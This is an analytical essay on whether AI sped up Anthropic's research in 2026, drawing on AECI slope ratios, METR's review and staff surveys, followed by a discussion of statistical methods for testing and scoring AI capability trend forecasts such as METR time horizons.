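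Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June 2026. Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate and "not further accelerating". Two models about the same distance above the old line suggest a one-time jump, after which growth returned to its earlier pace.

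A jump can produce a high slope ratio for months. If a trend rises by b points a year and jumps once by J points, the ratio calculated T years after the breakpoint is about

1 + J / (b × T)

With J at 5.8 and b at 13.6, the ratio is 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six months and 1.4 after a year. A lasting doubling of the pace would keep the ratio at 2 however long the window. The ratios in the Mythos Preview card therefore could not distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in pace.

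The rule for record holders also became less clear. Claude Opus 5 had an AECI of 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 had 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic called the Opus 5 score nominally its highest so far, but treated the model as non-frontier because the difference was within the error, and left the ratio unchanged. Under the original rule, Opus 5 would have counted as a record holder. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, which weakens the view that only the Mythos family had risen above it. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive. It also refits all AECI scores whenever it adds models, so earlier scores shift slightly from card to card.

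The estimates rose again later in the year. According to Mowshowitz, the ratio was about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest line, and the speedup was at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether AI caused the bend

The policy requires AI to have caused the acceleration, and a trend's slope cannot show what caused it. Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards by April 2026 but gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI.

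Anthropic had traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that the models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but gave further details only to external reviewers, so the public cannot check it. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

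Another reason was that the slope measures past progress. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't be used to judge what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. This is a fair point about one model, but it is a weaker argument that the threshold hasn't been crossed, because the threshold concerns the company's pace of progress, whichever model is responsible.

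The remaining reason comes from a staff survey, in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the gain employees reported.

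Cotra does a similar calculation. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires algorithmic progress to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra concludes that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast at first, and about ten times as fast after some months, because the easiest ideas run out. On these assumptions, a fourfold gain would raise the overall pace by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, which agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. But Anthropic requires a roughly 40-fold gain, which implies that researchers' speed matters much less than Cotra assumes.

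The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything would. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

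### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic's own estimate was close to the threshold. The company said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

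METR conducted this review as part of a larger assessment. For that assessment, its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The staff concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, based partly on an AECI slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio compares the slope since October 2025 with the slope over the previous 19 months.

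Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the error in the scores. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of vertical scale therefore affects the ratio more than the score error does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

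#### A jump or a lasting change

METR's data extended further than the system cards because they included unreleased models, which METR dated by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Adding these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

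A jump could still explain much of the ratio. If models appeared evenly over the year after October 2025, a 5.8-point jump halfway through would by itself make the fitted line about one and a half times as steep as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope. This fit matched the data quite well, and its slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. Some of the unreleased models also seem to be early versions of models already on the chart, so they add less information than the same number of distinct models would.

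#### METR's evidence on the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher called hiring probably the biggest factor, and another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

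Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, arguing that the details could help other developers move faster. METR's judgement about the cause therefore deserves more weight than the public data alone would justify, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning, and METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling.

### AECI scores and pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a second measure that could help locate the source of a bend. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's loss curve alongside its capability trend.

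Loss and AECI scores can diverge widely. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, at about 0.876 against 0.902, but a lower AECI score, at 137 against 149. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so it can fall steadily while capability accelerates.

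If the AECI bent upwards and the loss trend did not, the acceleration probably came from reinforcement learning or other later training. It would still be unclear whether people or AI systems had made the improvements. Loss also has weaknesses as a measure. Developers can shift it by changing the training or the format of the test, and each developer measures it with its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. The historical rate also depends on the start date as much as it does for the AECI.

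### Which period counts as the historical rate

METR's baseline is the average rate over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The fastest rate cannot be lower than the average, so the ratio under the policy is at most METR's 1.9 and could be well below it. Cotra still thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but she describes METR's baseline as the previous 12 months.

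Anthropic may also have been unusually slow during the baseline period. In a November 2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models show the 2024 acceleration but Anthropic's do not. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning training, but later. On this view, each company sped up once, and the frontier's pace did not double a second time.

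Kaplan's AECI scores make it possible to try other baselines. On METR's chart, the recent slope is about 29 points a year.

| Baseline | Points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, March 2024 – October 2025 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2024 – February 2025 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, October 2024 – February 2025 | 20 | 1.4 |
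| GPT-4o to o3, May 2024 – April 2025 | 24 | 1.2 |

The four months from October 2024 are too short to count as sustained, and they have the same problem as the two months after Opus 4.6. OpenAI's rate covers eleven months, but it includes the one-time jump from ordinary to reasoning models, and the AECI measures other companies' models less reliably. Still, OpenAI's progress in 2024–2025, before AI could do much research, was almost as fast as Anthropic's in 2026. So a pace of 29 points a year is not by itself a sign that AI is speeding up research. The argument for AI as the cause depends on METR's interviews and the redacted evidence.

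### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The *AI 2027* team adopted METR's estimate within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. This matches a ratio of 1.9 if AI caused 80% of the increase, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 below 4%. The update put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

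They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
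|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research judgement at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in employees' estimates of their own speedup | mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date and depends directly on the speedup of 1.7. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions became slower. The 1.7 depends on METR's baseline. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers implies a speedup of 1.3, and its plausible range of ratios, 1.3 to 3, implies speedups of 1.2 to 2.6. A speedup of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. According to Mowshowitz, ryan_greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026.

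## Testing a trend on data it has not seen

The forecasts for 2027 and the dispute over Anthropic's pace both depend on a baseline that analysts chose after seeing the scores. Some methods reduce the errors this can cause, but only comparing a trend with new data can show whether it predicts anything.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for the whole analysis before the data exist. For an AI trend, an analyst would register the measure, the start date, the curve and the rule for including models, and then wait for new models. The new scores cannot influence these choices, which removes the problem Gelman and Loken described.

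Preregistration cannot provide a test on unseen data when the scores are already public. Someone who today registers a fit to the 2019–2026 horizons already knows roughly what it will show. A registered curve can also be wrong.

The plan also needs rules for awkward cases. For example, Anthropic's decision to leave Claude Opus 5 out of its frontier series would have been more convincing if the company had published the rule it used before scoring the model.

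### Reporting every defensible analysis

An analyst who already has the data can run every reasonable analysis and report all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues named this multiverse analysis in 2016. In 2020, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a related method, specification-curve analysis, which sorts the results by size and shows which analytic choices produced each one.

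The method can also test all the results together. The analyst creates many data sets that contain no effect, runs every analysis on each one and checks how often the results are as strong overall as the real ones. For the 480 possible analyses of an AI trend, the analyst would simulate steady growth with realistic noise and count how often a simulated series shows as many apparent breaks as the real one. The simulation accounts for false alarms that occur in clusters.

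In a March 2026 review of its modelling choices, similar to a small multiverse analysis, METR tried eleven other ways of describing how a model's success rate falls with task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

To check which descriptions predicted best, METR then left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the models' results on the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, which a simple count of the eleven results would not have shown. METR's standard method estimates the steepness separately for each model.

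Held-out tasks test how well a curve measures an existing model, not whether the trend across models will continue. A multiverse analysis also can't correct an error that all its versions share, such as a task suite that favours one kind of skill.

### Averaging over curves

An analyst who can't choose between curves can average their forecasts, weighting each curve by its plausibility. The forecasts should be averaged as probabilities rather than dates, because some curves never reach the threshold. Of the four curves fitted in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, three almost certainly reach a one-month horizon by June 2029, and the saturating curve almost never does. Equal weights therefore give a probability of about 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the saturating curve's weight, which the data could not determine.

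Averaging forecasts from different curves helps most when their errors differ. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two rules for forecasting costs. Under the generalised Moore's law, costs fall by a constant share each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant share each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Averaging two forecasts with the same typical error reduces that error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

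### Testing old forecasts on 53 technologies

To find out how large forecast errors usually are, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested one simple method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

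Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are permanent. The forecast starts at the newest value and adds the average change over the past m years for each year ahead. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, the variance of the error t years ahead is

K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. The second comes from error in estimating μ. For a forecast two years ahead, the bracket is 2.67 with six past years and 4 with only two, so the shorter window makes the typical error 22% larger. In practice the analyst must also estimate K, which further increases the expected squared error when m is small.

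The longer window is biased if the pace has changed. If the pace rose by δ two years ago, four of the six years reflect the old pace, which makes the forecast for two years ahead too low by 4δ/3. The two-year window has more variance, but it is still better overall if δ is larger than 0.87K. This threshold equals one standard error of the estimated change in pace between the first four years and the last two, so an analyst can't reliably tell from the data whether the change was large enough to justify the shorter window.

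Farmer and Lafond measured the errors by hindcasting, which means pretending to be at a past date and forecasting what came next. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with t roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, which they attributed to shocks that tend to carry over into the next year. Lengthening the window from 4 to 16 years reduced the errors. Tests with windows of up to 35 years showed a similar pattern, although only five technologies had enough data for the longest window. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

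These results may not fully apply to AI. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, and cost is measured in a clearer unit than capability. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, had shocks about as large as its average yearly gain.

### How METR's trends performed

METR published its original trends on 19 March 2025, when the leading horizon was 59 minutes. The table extends two of them from that date: the long-run trend, with a doubling time of 212 days, and the 2024 trend, with a doubling time of 104 days. The last row uses *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. It reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a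 working week. The table treats this as a 50% horizon of 40 hours on the date of the update.

| Model | Measured | 212-day trend | 104-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.8 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.2 hours | 11 hours |
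| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 7.2 hours | 58 hours |

The long-run trend was too low every time, by a factor of more than five by November 2026. The 2024 trend stayed within about half a doubling of the measurements, although Kwa and colleagues had considered the 2024 speedup hard to distinguish from noise.

At the fast end of METR's 95% interval for the long-run trend, the doubling time is 171 days, which still predicts a horizon of only 12 hours in November 2026. That interval assumes a constant rate, whereas Farmer and Lafond's method allows for permanent shocks and gives a much wider range. The longest horizon each March from 2019 to 2025 was 2 seconds, 2 seconds, 9 seconds, 36 seconds, 5 minutes, 9 minutes and 59 minutes. The average gain is 1.8 doublings a year, with a standard deviation (K) of about 1.2 doublings. The central forecast for November 2026 is then 8 hours,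 with an 80% range from 1.3 to 46 hours. The 40-hour result is inside that range, so by this method it was high but not extraordinary.

The success of the 2024 trend might suggest that analysts should always use the most recent data. METR's January 2026 trends are evidence against such a rule. This table shows what each start date implied for 20 November 2026, with the January trends counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.5:

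| Trend published | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 hours | 9 hours | 58 hours |
| January 2026 | 19 hours | 36 hours | 89 hours |

The trend from 2024 was closest in the first case, and the trend from 2023 was closest in the second. In January, the trend from 2024 was too high by a factor of more than two.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 is easier to score because it included a range. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is at her 80th percentile, with six weeks of the year left. Her median was too low, but she gave a reasonable probability to what happened.

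Cotra had already called the forecast too conservative on 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally and relied more on results from individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

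Her new guess was over 100 hours, which now looks too high. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months.

Part of Cotra's reasoning was that people usually split year-long projects into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI agents could divide work as well as people do, a model that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length, and its horizon would rise very quickly. Cotra thought this would probably not work fully, because the pieces depend on each other and someone has to understand the whole. A horizon of about 40 hours is too short to test the idea.

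### Other dated forecasts

Lee expected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. At those rates, a horizon starting from that of Opus 4.6 reaches 40 hours between December 2026 and February 2027, so the date for 40-hour tasks was at most a few months late.

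Forecasters have also expected too much. ryan_greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was less than a third as long. The curve on the *AI 2027* website was also too high.

Predictions of a slowdown have done no better so far. Ge and colleagues' S-curve failed within about two months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, but this prediction is hard to judge because the post's summary doesn't specify how much slower growth must become. Faisal's reported doubling time is almost the same as the 3.5-month doubling time used in the post's forecast, which suggests no slowdown. But going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March to 40 hours in November corresponds to a doubling time of about 190 days, which suggests a large slowdown. METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, is too wide to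 show which is right.

### Limits of scoring forecasts

The five rows in the table of METR's trends are not independent tests, because all the forecasts start from the same date and a permanent shock affects every later measurement. In a random walk with a known average pace, the errors after times t₁ and t₂ have a correlation of √(t₁/t₂), where t₁ is the shorter time. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the correlation is about 0.95, so the second result adds little to the first. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this overlap by simulating their whole set of forecasts many times.

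The table also combines results from different task suites. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have scores from the original suite, the next two models from the January 2026 version, and GPT-6 Astra from the November version. The January change alone raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, more than any of the 2024 trend's errors. Models measured on both suites can link the two scales, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January.

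The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The later interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, excludes the 2.8 hours predicted by the long-run trend but is too wide to distinguish between most of the faster forecasts. Kinniment and colleagues estimated how long humans would take on the much longer tasks they added in November, so the newest horizons depend heavily on those estimates.

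A forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In the 2024 trend, horizons double steadily every 104 days. They doubled about every 135 days between o1 and GPT-5, every 100 days from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview (using GPT-5's score on the newer tasks) and every 190 days after that. The forecast came close partly because the change of tasks in January 2026 raised the scores. From 59 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, horizons doubled every 114 days on average. If the change raised later models' scores as much as it raised GPT-5's, the average without the change would be about 130 days. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence for a constant rate, and it does not show what drove the growth.

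### A test for the next claimed acceleration

An analyst could avoid many of these problems by registering a test as soon as someone claims a new acceleration, before the next models have scores. A plan for a claim that progress has doubled in pace could look like this:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Logarithm of the 50% horizon on METR's November 2026 tasks, with the tasks, human times and scoring formula frozen |
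| Models | Main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, dated by public release, whether or not they set records |
| Start date | 12 September 2024, the release of o1-preview |
| Rival curves | The average pace since the start date; twice that pace from the date of the claim; half that pace; doublings that each take 10% less time than the last |
| Error score | Logarithm of the probability each curve gave to all the new measurements together |
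| Date of judgment | Twelve months after the claim |

Including models that don't set records avoids disputes over near-ties and reduces the effect of lucky scores. The start date marks the arrival of reasoning models, so the reason for choosing it doesn't depend on the new data. METR would need to measure enough models from 2024 and 2025 on the November tasks to establish the earlier pace.

Each curve must give probabilities for a range of outcomes, because a single line gives no probability to score. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with measurement error added, can supply the spread. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* used proper scoring rules to compare its estimates with METR's. Scoring all the measurements together,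 accounting for their correlations, prevents one shock from counting several times.

Waiting longer to judge a forecast gives stronger evidence but delays the answer. If horizons double every 3.6 months on the steady forecast, a year at twice that pace would put them 3.3 doublings above it. With K at 1.2 doublings, two past years of data and measurement errors of half a doubling, the standard deviation of the forecast error is about 1.6 doublings. If both curves have this spread, a result exactly on the faster curve favours it by about eight to one. After six months, the same calculation gives less than three to one. An analyst could publish the six-month result but should not treat it as final.

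This timetable would suit the forecasts Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026, since those forecasts put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. However, the test would measure only how fast public models improve, not how much of the change AI had caused.

Tasks long enough to measure the horizon may run out first. From 40 hours, the steady curve reaches 400 hours after a year and the doubled one about 4,000, or two working years. METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so timing one person on one 400-hour task would cost at least $20,000. The plan should therefore state in advance when a horizon is too uncertain to count, and name a substitute measure such as the ECI, with its own rival curves. If the substitute can't separate the curves either, the analyst should report that the test was inconclusive instead of looking for another measure.
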